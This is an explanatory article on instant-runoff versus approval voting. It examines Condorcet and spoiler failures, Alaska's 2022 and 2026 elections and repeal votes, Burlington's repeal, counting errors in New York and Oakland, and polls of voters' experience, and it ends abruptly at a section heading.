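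Real ballots don't show distances, so McCune and Wilson used other measures for them. One comes from Bucklin voting, an old method that adds second choices to first choices when nobody has a majority. After reducing each race to three candidates, they found that IRV elected the candidate who would finish last under Bucklin in two of 401 American elections and none of 325 Australian ones. The two American cases were Moab and the 2021 race in Ward 2 of Minneapolis, which had no Condorcet winner.

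### Whether Begich should have won

Some defenders of IRV don't accept that Alaska's result was a failure. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (Hyman, Otis et al., 2023), two of whose authors worked at FairVote, distinguishes broad support from core support. Begich had more broad support than Peltola, because more people ranked him above her than below her. Core support leaves out voters who prefer another major candidate to both. Without the ballots that ranked Palin first, Peltola beats Begich by 75,799 to 53,810.

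Defenders of ignoring the second choices of Peltola's and Palin's supporters appeal to freedom of association. Parties let only their own members choose a nominee, and by the same logic Democrats should not decide which Republican is stronger, and Palin's supporters should not decide between her two opponents. Begich's supporters do get a say between Peltola and Palin, because he finished last and counts as a minor candidate.

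The argument explains what IRV's winner has a majority of, but it is a weak independent reason to prefer IRV. Hyman and colleagues define major and minor candidates by the order in which IRV ranks them and prove that IRV is the only method that meets their criterion, so the criterion just restates IRV. The analogy with primaries also fits poorly, since a general election chooses a representative for Palin's supporters too. IRV did not count their preferences between Peltola and Begich because Palin finished 5,163 votes ahead of Begich.

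A simpler defense of IRV is that voters may not accept a winner with the fewest first choices. McCune and colleagues note that in a three-candidate race, the Condorcet winner always has the fewest first choices when IRV elects somebody else. Begich was the first choice of only 28.5 percent of Alaska's voters, and many people would reasonably ask why the third-place candidate should win. Approval voting avoids this objection because its winner always has the most votes in the published count.

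### Why approval voting has no comparable failure rate

Ranked ballots can show that IRV failed to elect a Condorcet winner. Approval ballots don't record how voters rank the candidates, so they can't show that approval voting did the same. A search of the Fargo or St. Louis ballots would therefore find no failures, no matter how many voters would have preferred another candidate.

Measuring how often approval voting elects the Condorcet winner would require voters' rankings as well as their approvals, which means surveying them at the time of the election. Kloeckner quotes a claim by Brams and Fishburn that Condorcet candidates "almost always win" under approval voting, which they support with some elections where it is possible to check. This evidence is encouraging but much more limited than the evidence from hundreds of IRV elections. Estimates from ranked ballots depend on the assumed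 approval cutoff. In Alaska, raising the assumed average from 1.2 to 1.3 approvals per ballot changes the outcome from the Condorcet winner losing to the Condorcet winner winning.

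## Spoilers, similar candidates and who decides to run

Palin was a spoiler in Alaska's August 2022 election. She finished second to Peltola, but if she had not run and voters had ranked the other candidates in the same order, Begich would have beaten Peltola.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that removing a losing candidate never change the winner. Arrow's condition of the same name applies this idea to a whole group ranking. Independence of clones, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, is a weaker criterion that covers only very similar candidates. Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, define clones as candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. The criterion requires that one of the group still win if a winner gains clones, and that the winner stay the same if a loser gains them.

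### Why IRV passes the clone criterion

Suppose several clones replace a candidate X. Every ballot that would have counted for X now counts for one of the clones, with the other clones ranked right after it. When a clone is eliminated, all its ballots therefore move to a remaining clone. The other candidates have the same votes as if X had run, and the last remaining clone has all the votes X would have had.

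An outside candidate who finishes last while several clones remain has fewer votes than any one clone, and therefore fewer than all the clones together. That candidate would have finished last against X too. The outside candidates therefore drop out in the same order as before, and the last clone wins or loses exactly as X would have.

The proof assumes that voters rank all the clones. In Alaska's August 2022 election, 112,783 voters ranked a Republican first, but 29 percent of them ranked nobody else. Another 19,119 of them ranked Peltola between the two Republicans. If Palin and Begich had been true clones, whichever of them reached the final round would have beaten Peltola by 112,783 to 75,799.

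Palin's effect on the result was a center squeeze, and it shows that IRV fails the broader criterion. But no ranked method that follows the majority when two candidates remain can avoid spoilers completely. If majority preferences among three candidates form a cycle, whoever wins would lose head-to-head to one of the others, so removing the third candidate would change the winner.

### Why approval voting's result depends on the cutoff

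Approval voting passes both criteria if the marks on the ballots don't change. Removing a loser doesn't affect anyone else's total, so the winner stays ahead. A clone here is a candidate approved on exactly the same ballots as an existing one. The two have equal totals, so adding the clone can't change which camp wins.

Approval voting can fail both criteria if voters move their cutoff when the field changes. In this example, everyone ranks A and B next to each other:

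| Situation | 30 voters: A, B, C | 25 voters: B, A, C | 45 voters: C, A, B | Totals | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and C run | Approve A | Approve A | Approve C | A 55, C 45 | A |
| B enters and earlier marks stay | Approve A | Approve A and B | Approve C | A 55, C 45, B 25 | A |
| B enters and B's supporters drop A | Approve A | Approve B | Approve C | C 45, A 30, B 25 | C |

In the last row, B loses but changes the winner, so approval voting fails independence of irrelevant alternatives. B is also a clone of A, and the other camp now wins, so approval voting also fails independence of clones. IRV elects A in all three situations if everyone ranks sincerely.

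It is realistic to assume that voters' marks stay fixed when a new candidate is obscure, since few people would stop approving a favorite because an unknown candidate had entered. The assumption is less realistic when a serious candidate enters or leaves. In the 2025 St. Louis mayoral primary, 67 percent of voters approved only one candidate. If that candidate had withdrawn and their marks had stayed fixed, these voters would have cast blank ballots. Some might have done so, because many people who approve one candidate say they like nobody else, but others would surely have approved another candidate.

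Moving cutoffs are therefore the better assumption for contests where spoilers matter most. Under that assumption, both methods protect similar candidates only if each one's supporters also back the others. IRV makes this easier, because ranking a similar candidate second can't hurt a voter's favorite, while approving one can.

### How often IRV elections have spoilers

Graham-Squire and McCune counted an election as having a spoiler effect if removing some set of losers would have changed the winner. They found three among their 182 American elections (1.6 percent): Alaska in August 2022, Burlington in 2009 and Ward 2 of Minneapolis in 2021. In each, some rival would have beaten the winner head-to-head, so removing everyone else would have elected that rival. A method that always elects the Condorcet winner would have avoided the spoiler effect in Alaska and Burlington, but not in Minneapolis,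 where majority preferences formed a cycle.

McCune and Wilson's earlier study, *Ranked-Choice Voting and the Spoiler Effect* (2022), found two cases in 170 elections (1.2 percent). The two results are not independent, because 147 of those elections are also in the larger database. Spoilers were also rare in artificial elections that McCune and Wilson created by resampling real ballots.

The database leaves out 100 or more elections in which a candidate won a first-round majority. Spoilers are impossible in these elections because the winner keeps that majority when losers leave the race. Including them would lower the spoiler rate to about 1 percent.

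These rates describe only the candidates who chose to run. Researchers can delete Palin from the ballot file, but they can't add someone who stayed out, because nobody ranked that person. If parties persuade potential spoilers not to run, the measured rate falls even though IRV is no more resistant to spoilers. The rate could rise if more candidates enter because they believe IRV makes it safe. Deleting a candidate also assumes that the campaign, the turnout and everyone's other rankings would have stayed the same.

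The low rates are good evidence that spoilers have seldom decided American IRV elections, but weaker evidence about what would happen if parties stopped managing who runs.

### Two candidates named Dan Sullivan

Alaska's 2026 US Senate race tested how IRV handles a candidate who may have entered to split a rival's vote. Peltola challenged the Republican senator Dan S. Sullivan, and a retired teacher named Daniel J. Sullivan also ran. The Alaska Supreme Court had ordered officials to put the teacher on the primary ballot, according to ABC News' *Alaska Supreme Court says a man with the same name* (2026).

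In late October, the New York Times reported that Democrats had helped recruit the teacher to draw votes from the senator. The evidence was 12 sources, text messages and documents, according to ABC News' *Peltola campaign under fire after report that it recruited second Dan Sullivan* (2026). The Times report implicated members of Peltola's campaign, her lawyers and senior aides at the national Democratic committee for Senate races. The campaign said it had "no involvement with either Sullivan campaign", and the committee also denied involvement.

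A former Peltola campaign manager, fired in August, told the Times that Peltola was not directly involved but was "definitely aware". The manager later tried to retract her statements. Cole (2026), in *Another New York Times investigation on Peltola's campaign*, has no doubt that the manager holds a grudge against Peltola but notes that the Times did not rely on her word alone. Cole adds that nothing in the story suggests Democrats gave the teacher's campaign any money. Alaska's courts found nothing illegal about the candidacy. Gooding (2026), in *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*, reports that criminal investigations were still open in late November and that Peltola denied knowing of any scheme.

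Under plurality, the senator would have lost every vote that went to the teacher by mistake. In the FairVote article *Dan Sullivan faces Dan Sullivan for Alaska Senate seat*, Oberstaedt (2026) argued before the election that rankings reduce this problem. Voters who aren't sure which Sullivan is the senator can rank both, in either order. If the teacher is eliminated first, the ballots that ranked him above the senator move to the senator.

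This works only for voters who know they are unsure. Someone who confidently marks the wrong Sullivan has no reason to rank the other one, so that ballot is exhausted when the teacher is eliminated. The printed ballot did help voters tell the two apart, since it identified the senator as the incumbent and a registered Republican and listed no party for the teacher.

### What the rankings showed

In *Did the “second Dan Sullivan” affect Alaska's U.S. Senate election?*, also written for FairVote, Hutchinson (2026) used the cast vote record after the election to see whom the minor candidates' supporters preferred. The other minor candidate was Gerald Heikes, a Republican.

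| First choice | Votes | Preferred Peltola | Preferred the senator | Ranked neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel J. Sullivan | 4,829 | 34% | 23% | 43% |
| Gerald Heikes | 6,229 | 18% | 41% | 41% |

The two Sullivans had similar names, but voters did not treat them as clones. More of the teacher's supporters preferred Peltola to the senator than preferred the senator to Peltola. Of those who preferred Peltola, 73 percent ranked the Democrat first for governor, so Hutchinson suggests that many were Democratic-leaning voters casting a protest vote. That is plausible for this group, but it may not apply to the 43 percent who ranked neither major candidate. Some of them may have thought they were voting for the senator, but this can't be determined from the ballots.

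For a few days, second choices looked as if they might decide the race. On November 8, with 215,906 ballots counted, Peltola led the senator by 637 first choices. Hanson (2026), in *Ranked-Choice Twist*, estimated what the later rounds would do if the count ended there:

| Stage | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| First choices | Peltola ahead by 637 |
| Daniel J. Sullivan drops out | Peltola ahead by about 1,090 |
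| Heikes drops out | The senator ahead by about 333 |

On those partial figures, plurality would have elected Peltola, but IRV would have elected the senator because Heikes's supporters favored the senator. The second choices of the teacher's supporters widened Peltola's lead.

The remaining ballots favored Peltola, who finished with 144,486 votes to the senator's 131,965, as Gooding reports. Peltola's total was 50.1 percent of first choices, so officials did not need another round. The teacher's certified total of 4,765 was far smaller than the 12,521-vote margin, so even if all of those votes had been mistakes, correcting them would not have changed the winner.

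The race therefore showed little about how well IRV handles a decoy. Hutchinson concludes that IRV "blunted the impact of gamesmanship", but plurality would have produced the same winner. Based on Hutchinson's percentages, Peltola's lead would have shrunk by about 900 votes if the count had continued to two candidates. The partial count better illustrates what rankings can do, although it was only an estimate and involved a different minor candidate.

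### What approval ballots would have done

Under approval voting, a voter unsure which Sullivan was the senator could have marked both. Each mark would have counted in full, and approving the teacher would have carried almost no risk because he was so far behind. A voter who confidently marked only the wrong Sullivan would still not have helped the senator.

Peltola would probably have won under approval voting too. In Hutchinson's figures, which differ slightly from the certified ones, Peltola led the senator by 12,519 first choices, more than the 11,944 that the minor and write-in candidates received together. If everyone approved their first choice, the senator could therefore have won only with approvals from some of Peltola's supporters.

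A ranked ballot could give confused voters the same option if it allowed ties. Delemazure and Peters propose a form of IRV that counts a ballot as one full vote for each remaining candidate tied at the top. They prove that this version satisfies independence of clones, while a version that splits the vote among tied candidates does not. With splitting, a voter who ranks A and B equal first gives each half a vote. If A gains a clone whom the voter also ranks equal first, B's share falls to a third.

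### How the teacher reached the November ballot

Alaska's top-four primary, not IRV, put the teacher on the November ballot. In the primary, each voter picks one candidate from any party, and the four with the most votes advance. Peltola won 49.5 percent and the senator 41.4 percent, which left so few votes for the others that the teacher qualified with 2.5 percent and the Democrat David Leslie with 1.1 percent. Leslie then withdrew, and Heikes, who had finished fifth with 1 percent, took his place.

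The headline of CBS News' *Alaska's ranked-choice voting means a felon and 2 candidates* (2026) attributes the unusual field to ranked-choice voting, but the article's summary correctly attributes it to the primary. A state could hold a plurality election after the same primary and get the same four candidates. Maine uses IRV in its state primaries and for federal offices without a top-four primary. With party primaries, the teacher would have had to beat the senator for the Republican nomination.

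The primary can also split votes, which IRV can't correct later. Suppose 60 percent of voters support one camp and divide equally among its ten candidates, while the other 40 percent divide equally among the other camp's four. The smaller camp's candidates take all four places with 10 percent each, and the larger camp's are eliminated with 6 percent each. Alaska's full system therefore fails independence of clones, even though the IRV count in November satisfies it.

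### Why candidates still withdraw

Parties in Alaska still try to reduce the number of their candidates after the primary. In 2024 Nancy Dahlstrom, the Republican lieutenant governor, finished third in the US House primary and withdrew. That left Nick Begich as the only major Republican against Peltola, and he won the seat.

Democrats did the same in the 2026 governor's race. *Tom Begich withdraws his campaign and endorses Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins* (Green, 2026) reports that Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins finished first in a field of 17 with 36,961 votes, and that Tom Begich, a Democrat and Nick's uncle, finished second with 34,149. Together they had 43 percent of the vote. Tom Begich then withdrew, saying the strongest path to victory was to unite Democratic "voters, donors and resources" behind one candidate.

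Winger (2026) reports in *Many Alaska Candidates for Statewide Office Withdraw* that many other candidates left the three statewide races before the August 31 deadline. Brooks (2026) called this stage a "silent primary" in *After Alaska’s ‘final four’ primary*.

These decisions suggest that politicians don't fully trust rankings to reunite their voters, though vote splitting wasn't their only concern. ABC News' *Democrats aim to unite behind one candidate in Alaska governor's race* (2026) reports that Tom Begich's campaign had raised more than $1.3 million and would have needed millions more to continue. Nick Begich urged Republicans to rally behind one candidate for governor but said he would rank any other Republican who stayed in the race.

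The August 2022 ballots show why parties worry and how they can misjudge the problem. Only half of Nick Begich's ballots moved to Palin. Another 29 percent moved to Peltola, but those voters preferred Peltola to Palin and would not have helped Palin if Begich had withdrawn. His withdrawal could have gained Palin at most the 21 percent of his ballots that ran out, and only if those voters would have chosen her in a two-candidate race.

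If Palin had withdrawn instead, a Republican would have won. A party therefore has to know which of its candidates would do better in the final round. The primary doesn't measure that, because each voter picks only one name. In both 2024 and 2026, the candidate with fewer primary votes withdrew. If Republicans had applied that rule to the first-choice votes of August 2022, they would have kept Palin and lost.

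Approval voting would not remove the pressure on candidates to withdraw, because two allied campaigns would each have a reason to discourage voters from approving the other's candidate. Nagel calls this the Burr dilemma.

### When it pays to recruit a spoiler

Both parties encourage candidates who might hurt the other side. Hutchinson cites an Axios report that groups aligned with the two parties spent over $16.5 million in 2026 promoting independent and third-party candidates in more than 40 congressional races. In 2024, Alaska's Republican Party supported an imprisoned Democrat's effort to stay on the ballot against Peltola, according to the Democrats' Senate committee.

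A decoy candidate with 2 percent of the vote can decide a close plurality race, but under IRV that candidate is eliminated early and can do damage only through ballots that rank neither major candidate. To spoil an IRV election as Palin did, a candidate needs enough first choices to eliminate a stronger contender, which is much harder to arrange than recruiting a decoy whose name resembles a rival's.

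## What happened after disputed results

Researchers know of two American single-winner races in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who would have beaten every rival head-to-head: Burlington's 2009 mayoral election and Alaska's August 2022 special election. Burlington voters later repealed IRV, while Alaska voters have kept it twice. The main complaints in both places had little to do with the Condorcet winner, and the previous voting methods would probably not have elected that candidate either.

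### Burlington's mayoral election of 2009

Bob Kiss, a member of Vermont's Progressive Party, won Burlington's first IRV election for mayor in 2006 and ran again in 2009. His main rivals were the Republican Kurt Wright and the Democrat Andy Montroll. Graham-Squire and McCune give the ballots as they stood when only these three remained:

| Ranked first | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | Nobody second | Total |
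|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | | 1,289 | 3,297 |

Wright led with 3,297 votes, Kiss had 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll dropped out, and Kiss beat Wright. The same ballots give all three head-to-head results:

| Contest | Result | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Montroll against Kiss | Montroll 4,067, Kiss 3,477 | 590 |
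| Montroll against Wright | Montroll 4,597, Wright 3,668 | 929 |
| Kiss against Wright | Kiss 4,314, Wright 4,064 | 250 |

Montroll was the Condorcet winner and Wright the Condorcet loser. The election also failed monotonicity. Suppose 450 people who ranked only Wright, and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second, had put Kiss first instead. Wright would have been eliminated with 2,547 votes, seven fewer than Montroll, and Montroll would then have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927.

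In March 2010, Burlington repealed IRV by 3,972 votes to 3,669. Kiss had become unpopular by then because of the troubled finances of Burlington Telecom, a company the city owned. Much of the energy for repeal also came from Wright's supporters, who objected that he had lost despite leading on first choices. IRV is designed to allow this by letting a candidate come from behind on second choices. Political scientists and mathematicians wrote about a different issue, Montroll's head-to-head wins. Wright had the weakest claim of the three under the Condorcet criterion because he lost head-to-head to both Montroll and Kiss.

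The repeal restored an older rule, under which the top two candidates went to a separate runoff if no one won 40 percent of the vote. Wright had only 37 percent even after the IRV count had narrowed to three candidates, so the old rule would have sent Wright and Kiss to a runoff and eliminated Montroll, just as IRV did. The runoff might have drawn different voters and elected Wright instead of Kiss.

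Burlington voted in 2021 to bring IRV back for city council elections and in 2023 to extend it to the mayor's race. The counting rule is the same, so it can still eliminate a candidate like Montroll. The readoption suggests that this was not voters' main objection in 2010, although the electorate had changed a good deal in eleven years.

### What Alaskans complained about after 2022

Alaskans adopted IRV and the top-four primary together in 2020, with 51 percent of the vote. After losing the first election under the new system, Palin called IRV "crazy," "convoluted," and "confusing." Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas called it "a scam to rig elections," as Graham-Squire and McCune record. Palin was then the first to sign a repeal petition, according to Juneau Empire's *What Alaska voters should know as they consider a repeal*.

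Begich had more reason to complain than Palin, who would have lost to either rival head-to-head. Yet Begich, by then a congressman, was among the Republicans who urged voters to "rank the red" in 2026 (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, FairVote).

Phillip Izon, who started the petition, told the Juneau Empire that the idea came from watching his grandfather struggle with a ranked ballot. Izon blamed confusion for the low turnout in November 2022. Juli Lucky, who managed the campaign against repeal, replied that new district lines and a special election had confused people that year, and that voters had filled out 99.8 percent of ballots properly. That figure shows that voters could complete the form, but not whether they understood how the ballots would be counted, and it leaves out anyone who stayed home because of the new ballot.

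Izon also warned that someone could pay for a candidate to reach the top four and then drop out. This warning is closer to a voting criterion because it concerns spoilers, but the top-four primary creates that opportunity, as it did for the second Dan Sullivan in 2026.

In its slides, *2026 Ballot Initiative Repeal of Ranked Choice Voting*, the campaign group Repeal Now describes exhausted ballots as "trashed" and counts about 11,000 of them in the August 2022 race. The group also objects that Peltola won although 60 percent of voters had chosen a member of another party in the first round. Both numbers are about right. Clelland's table has 11,290 exhausted ballots, and 59.8 percent of voters ranked a Republican first.

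Only 61,102 voters, or 32 percent, ranked both Republicans above Peltola, so the second complaint does not show a failure of mutual majority, the criterion that protects a majority split between similar candidates. The rest of the 60 percent either ranked one Republican and nobody else or put Peltola second. The ballots do support a different complaint, that more voters preferred Begich to Peltola than the reverse, but that is an argument for Begich and gives little support to the system the campaign wanted to restore.

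With the August ballots, plurality would have elected Peltola, who had the most first choices. Under the old system, a party primary would have forced Republicans to pick one candidate. If they had picked Palin, who led Begich on first choices, Peltola would probably still have won. Begich might have won the primary, since its electorate would have been different, but the old system had no rule favoring a Condorcet winner.

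### The repeal that failed by 743 votes

Alaskans first voted on repeal in November 2024. With about 70 percent of ballots counted, repeal led by 5,487 votes, according to Independent Voter News' *Alaska Voters Reject Repeal of Open Primaries and Ranked Choice Voting, Again* (2026). About 53.6 percent of late ballots were against repeal, and opponents took the lead on November 18, nearly two weeks after election day.

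The Alaska Republican Party asked for a recount, which widened the margin against repeal from 737 votes to 743. The Alaska Lieutenant Governor's Office announced the recount totals, 160,973 against repeal and 160,230 for it, in *Lieutenant Governor Nancy Dahlstrom Announces Completion of Ballot Measure 2 Recount* (2024). Ballotpedia (2026) calls this the narrowest result for any ballot measure in the state's history.

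Repeal Now argues in its slides that IRV results take too long and create distrust. But the 2024 measure was a yes-or-no question with no rankings to count, and its result still took two weeks and reversed the election-night lead. Scott Kendall, who helped write the 2020 reform, attributes the delay to mail voting. In Petersburg Pilot's *Alaskans to vote on ballot measure that would overhaul state election system* (2026), he says that nearly a quarter of the state's precincts must vote by mail and that the ranked count takes seconds. IRV does add a wait when no candidate has a majority, because the first-choice leader can still lose, but in Alaska that wait mostly overlaps with the wait for ballots.

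Some politicians who had benefited from the system still opposed it. The Juneau Empire names two Republican legislators, Julie Coulombe and Tom McKay, who supported repeal even though they had trailed on first choices and won on later ones.

### The larger defeat in 2026

Supporters of repeal began collecting signatures again in 2025, and Alaskans voted on a second measure on November 3, 2026. *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (Percival, 2026) gives the unofficial count of November 13 as 53.52 percent against repeal and 46.48 percent for it, a lead of 18,655 votes. Huang reports that the result was 54 to 46 percent after officials had counted all the ballots, and that more people voted against repeal than for any statewide candidate. The state certified its results on November 23.

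The margin thus grew from about a quarter of a percentage point to more than seven points. It is tempting to treat this as a rise in confidence in IRV, but the measure covered much more than the counting rule. It would also have

- replaced the top-four primary with party primaries, from which the parties could exclude some voters;
- repealed a rule that donors of more than $2,000 disclose the original source of their money.

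Kendall called the measure "a bit of a Trojan horse" and said that repealing IRV was only a fraction of what it did. His side had a reason to draw attention away from IRV, but the measure's other effects did matter to voters. At a state hearing in July, several opponents of the measure spoke about campaign money or party primaries. One had resented having to take a Republican ballot under the old system. Nearly two thirds of Alaska's registered voters belong to neither major party, so party primaries may have been less popular than IRV.

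Party loyalty also explains much of the vote. Alaska News' *Ranked-choice repeal trails, with less crossover voting than in 2024* (2026) found in a partial count that only about one in eight voters who ranked Senator Sullivan first voted to keep IRV. President Trump had campaigned against the system for years, and Elon Musk gave money to the repeal effort, as Daily Sitka Sentinel's *Alaska voters reject ballot measure seeking to repeal open primaries* (2026) reports. Democrats did better in Alaska in 2026 than in 2024, when Peltola lost her House seat, so part of the shift on repeal may reflect who voted in 2026 rather than changed opinions of the method.

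Money is a less convincing explanation, because opponents of repeal won by a larger margin even though their financial advantage had shrunk. They outspent supporters by about 100 to 1 in 2024. By late July 2026, they had raised $5.75 million to the supporters' $1.1 million, or about five to one, according to the Petersburg Pilot.

The Senate race also ended in a dispute, over alleged spoiler candidates rather than the count. Alaska Beacon's *Alaska Division of Elections certifies 2026 election results* (2026) reports that Sullivan accepted the certified result and said the investigations into those candidates would answer the remaining questions.

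### Counting errors in New York and Oakland

A candidate who wins because of a voting paradox is still the official winner under the rules. A counting error, however, can lead officials to announce the wrong totals or seat the wrong person, which people can recognize as a problem without knowing social choice theory.

New York City's Board of Elections made such an error in its first mayoral primary under IRV. On June 29, 2021, the board published a provisional ranked count that included about 135,000 test ballots, which staff had failed to clear from the system. Eric Adams's campaign pointed out that the total was far higher than on election night. The board withdrew the figures within hours and published corrected ones the next day. Adams led in both versions and won the final count, but the mistake gave opponents of IRV an easy example to cite.

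Oakland's error was worse because it changed the winner. Alameda County certified Nick Resnick as the winner of the 2022 race for school director in District 4, then announced in late December that its software had used the wrong setting. Some voters had left the first ranking blank and marked a lower one. Under the city's rules, their next choice should have counted in the first round, but the software left those ballots out of that round. The correction moved Mike Hutchinson from third place to first, and a court declared him the winner in 2023.

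The same ballots also contain several voting paradoxes, but none of them led to the lawsuit, which was about whether the county had followed its own rules.

Close eliminations make an IRV race vulnerable to both paradoxes and small mistakes. In the correct count, Hutchinson only narrowly avoided elimination, so a wrong setting that affected a small number of ballots could decide who reached the final round and therefore who won. That error could not occur under approval voting, because an approval ballot has no first ranking to leave blank. Test ballots left in a system, as in New York, would inflate the totals under any method.

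Counting errors also seem more likely than voting paradoxes to be used as arguments in other places. One of Repeal Now's slides, headed "Increased Irregularities", lists a "technical snafu" and a first-place finisher "coming in third", apparently a reference to Oakland. The Alaska campaign could use a California software mistake because it takes one sentence to explain. Counting errors may therefore have hurt IRV's reputation more than any paradox has. But New York and Oakland both kept IRV after their errors.

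### How approval voting was adopted, banned and abandoned

Fargo voters adopted approval voting by a wide margin in 2018, after crowded city commission races in which candidates had won with small shares of the vote. In 2020, St. Louis voters adopted it for the city's primaries, also by a wide margin.

Fargo stopped using approval voting because North Dakota banned it. Governor Doug Burgum vetoed a bill against approval voting and IRV in 2023, arguing for local control, but his successor, Kelly Armstrong, signed a similar one in 2025. Supporters of the ban wanted one simple and uniform way of voting across the state. The law bans both methods although they fail different criteria, and in Fargo's three approval elections the losing side could never show that the wrong candidate had won. The ban is therefore evidence of what state legislators wanted, but only weak evidence of whether Fargo's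 voters trusted their results.

Private organizations have dropped approval voting for less political reasons. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, adopted it in 1987 and dropped it in 2002. Its executive director said that few members approved more than one candidate and that the association no longer needed the system. That pattern is consistent with heavy bullet voting, but the explanation doesn't show whether members feared hurting their favorites or liked only one candidate.

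Two of the reasons Dartmouth's alumni leaders gave for the change, vote splitting and winners without a majority, are more closely related to the voting criteria. But Stephen Smith won the last election before the change with approval from 55 percent of voters.

### Why states ban IRV

Repeal Now counts 19 states that ban IRV. The first two bans in the recent wave, in Tennessee and Florida, became law in early 2022, months before Alaska's first IRV election, so that election's paradoxes cannot have caused them. The two legislatures were not reacting to a disputed result in their own states either. Voters in Memphis and Sarasota had approved IRV years earlier, but neither city had ever used it.

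Sponsors of these laws have generally argued that ranking is confusing, delays results and discards votes. Only the last argument corresponds to a failure that researchers measure, ballot exhaustion, which voters can see in the official results without a recount. Monotonicity and the Condorcet criterion have played little visible part in these arguments.

Even a popular vote for a ban can be hard to interpret. Missouri voters approved a ban in 2024, but the same constitutional amendment said that only citizens may vote, and voters could not support one provision without the other. An exception in the amendment let St. Louis keep approval voting.

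### Which failures the published ballots reveal

Alaska posted its cast vote record on election night in 2026 and updated it during the count. FairVote used the file to tabulate the rounds itself and got nearly the same results as the state. It could also calculate final rounds that never took place. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won the governor's race outright with 51 percent of first choices, and Huang reports that he would have beaten the Republican Bernadette Wilson by 57.4 to 42.6 percent if the count had continued to two candidates.

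This openness helps people check an election, as it did in Oakland. It also provides evidence against IRV that no approval election can provide against approval voting. If Burlington's voters had cast approval ballots and each had marked only a first choice, Wright would have won with 3,297 approvals, 315 more than Kiss. The published ballots would have shown Wright as the clear winner, and nobody could have learned from them that he would have lost to either rival head-to-head.

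If the same share of voters in every group had also approved their second choice, Montroll would have overtaken Wright once that share passed 31 percent, or about 1.23 approvals per ballot. Three-candidate races in St. Louis have averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 approvals per ballot, so with a typical number of approvals Burlington might have elected either Montroll, the Condorcet winner, or Wright, the Condorcet loser.

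Critics of IRV can cite the elections in Burlington and Alaska, while the case against approval voting rests on hypothetical examples and suspicions about close races. People may accept approval voting results more readily because nothing on record contradicts them, but the lack of a visible failure isn't evidence that the most preferred candidate won.

### What a handful of cases can show about causes

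Graham-Squire and McCune mention Burlington's repeal to illustrate how a single failure "could potentially have large consequences". The repeal did follow the failure, but other places make it hard to say that one caused the other:

| Place and year | Failure or error | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Pierce County 2008 | Favorite betrayal | Voters repealed IRV in 2009 |
| Aspen 2009 | No known paradox | Voters repealed IRV in 2010 |
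| Burlington 2009 | Condorcet winner lost, monotonicity failure | Voters repealed IRV in 2010 and began restoring it in 2021 |
| New York 2021 | Test ballots in a provisional count | The city kept IRV |
| Minneapolis Ward 2 2021 | Monotonicity failures in both directions | The city kept IRV |
| Alaska, August 2022 | Condorcet winner lost, no-show paradox | Voters rejected repeal in 2024 and 2026 |
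| Oakland District 4 2022 | Wrong winner certified, several paradoxes | The city kept IRV |

Pierce County is the most useful comparison with Burlington. It repealed IRV at almost the same time, even though Pat McCarthy, who won its 2008 race for county executive, would have beaten each main rival head-to-head. The race did have a favorite betrayal failure, but Graham-Squire and McCune knew of no earlier study that had looked for such failures in real elections, so it is very unlikely to have influenced voters in 2009. Aspen repealed IRV without having had either kind of failure. A Condorcet failure is therefore not necessary for a repeal, and Alaska shows that it isn't sufficient.

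A disputed result could still make repeal more likely. Burlington's repeal would have failed if 152 of its supporters had voted the other way, and Alaska's 2024 repeal would have passed if 372 of its opponents had. Almost any influence could have decided votes that close, including an unpopular mayor, a late endorsement or some voters' sense that the wrong candidate had won. The totals show how many people voted for repeal, but not why they did or whether they knew that Montroll or Begich would have won head-to-head.

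## What surveys and experiments show about voters' trust

A repeal vote shows how many people want to drop a voting method, but not why. Pollsters have asked voters more directly, and a few researchers have run experiments in which people react to different ballots or results. Nearly all of this evidence is about IRV.

### Most voters find ranking easy

Polls regularly find that voters have little trouble with a ranked ballot, though campaigners for IRV ran or published many of them. The Fulcrum reports an exit poll from New York's first IRV primaries in 2021. Hutchinson and Mohamud (2025) report a later one in *Ranked choice voting in New York City's 2025 primaries*, which SurveyUSA conducted for FairVote, according to IVN's *NYC Exit Survey*. IVN's *Alaskans Have Spoken* and Oberstaedt's *New surveys* give figures for Alaska. The two newest polls appear in FairVote's *New Maine primary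 poll shows Bobby Charles, Hannah Pingree, and Joe Baldacci* (2026) and *Poll* (2026).

| Voters polled | Who ran or published the poll | Found it easy or simple |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 2021 | Common Cause New York and Rank the Vote NYC, with Edison Research | 95% |
| Alaska, August 2022 | MRG | 85% |
| Alaska, November 2022 | MRG | 79% |
| Alaska, 2024 | FairVote | 84% |
| New York, 2025 | SurveyUSA for FairVote | 96% |
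| Maine, 2026 | SurveyUSA with the Bangor Daily News, published by FairVote | 84% |
| Washington, DC, 2026 | SurveyUSA, published by FairVote | 78% |

Most voters in the newest polls also supported IRV. In New York, 76 percent wanted to keep or expand it. Among 1,048 likely primary voters in Maine, 70 percent supported being able to rank candidates, as did 74 percent of 542 voters in Washington.

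The sponsors are a reason to be cautious about the results but not to dismiss them. Respondents in New York described their own voting fairly accurately. There, 82 percent said they had ranked at least two candidates for mayor, and the ballots show that 78 percent did. It is harder to check whether people understand the count. New America's *The Voting Experience* points out that someone can cast an invalid ballot and still tell a pollster that they understood the system.

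A bigger limitation is that these polls mostly measure reactions to the ballot, often before people know the result. FairVote's *Maine Voters Want to Keep RCV* (2018) describes a 2018 Election Day survey, conducted by the Bangor Daily News with Colby College and FairVote, in which a large majority wanted to keep IRV. Those voters did not yet know that Bruce Poliquin, a Republican congressman who led on first choices, would lose his seat in the ranked count. The 2026 Maine poll ended before the primary, and SurveyUSA began interviewing voters in Washington four days before election day.

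### Confidence in the count

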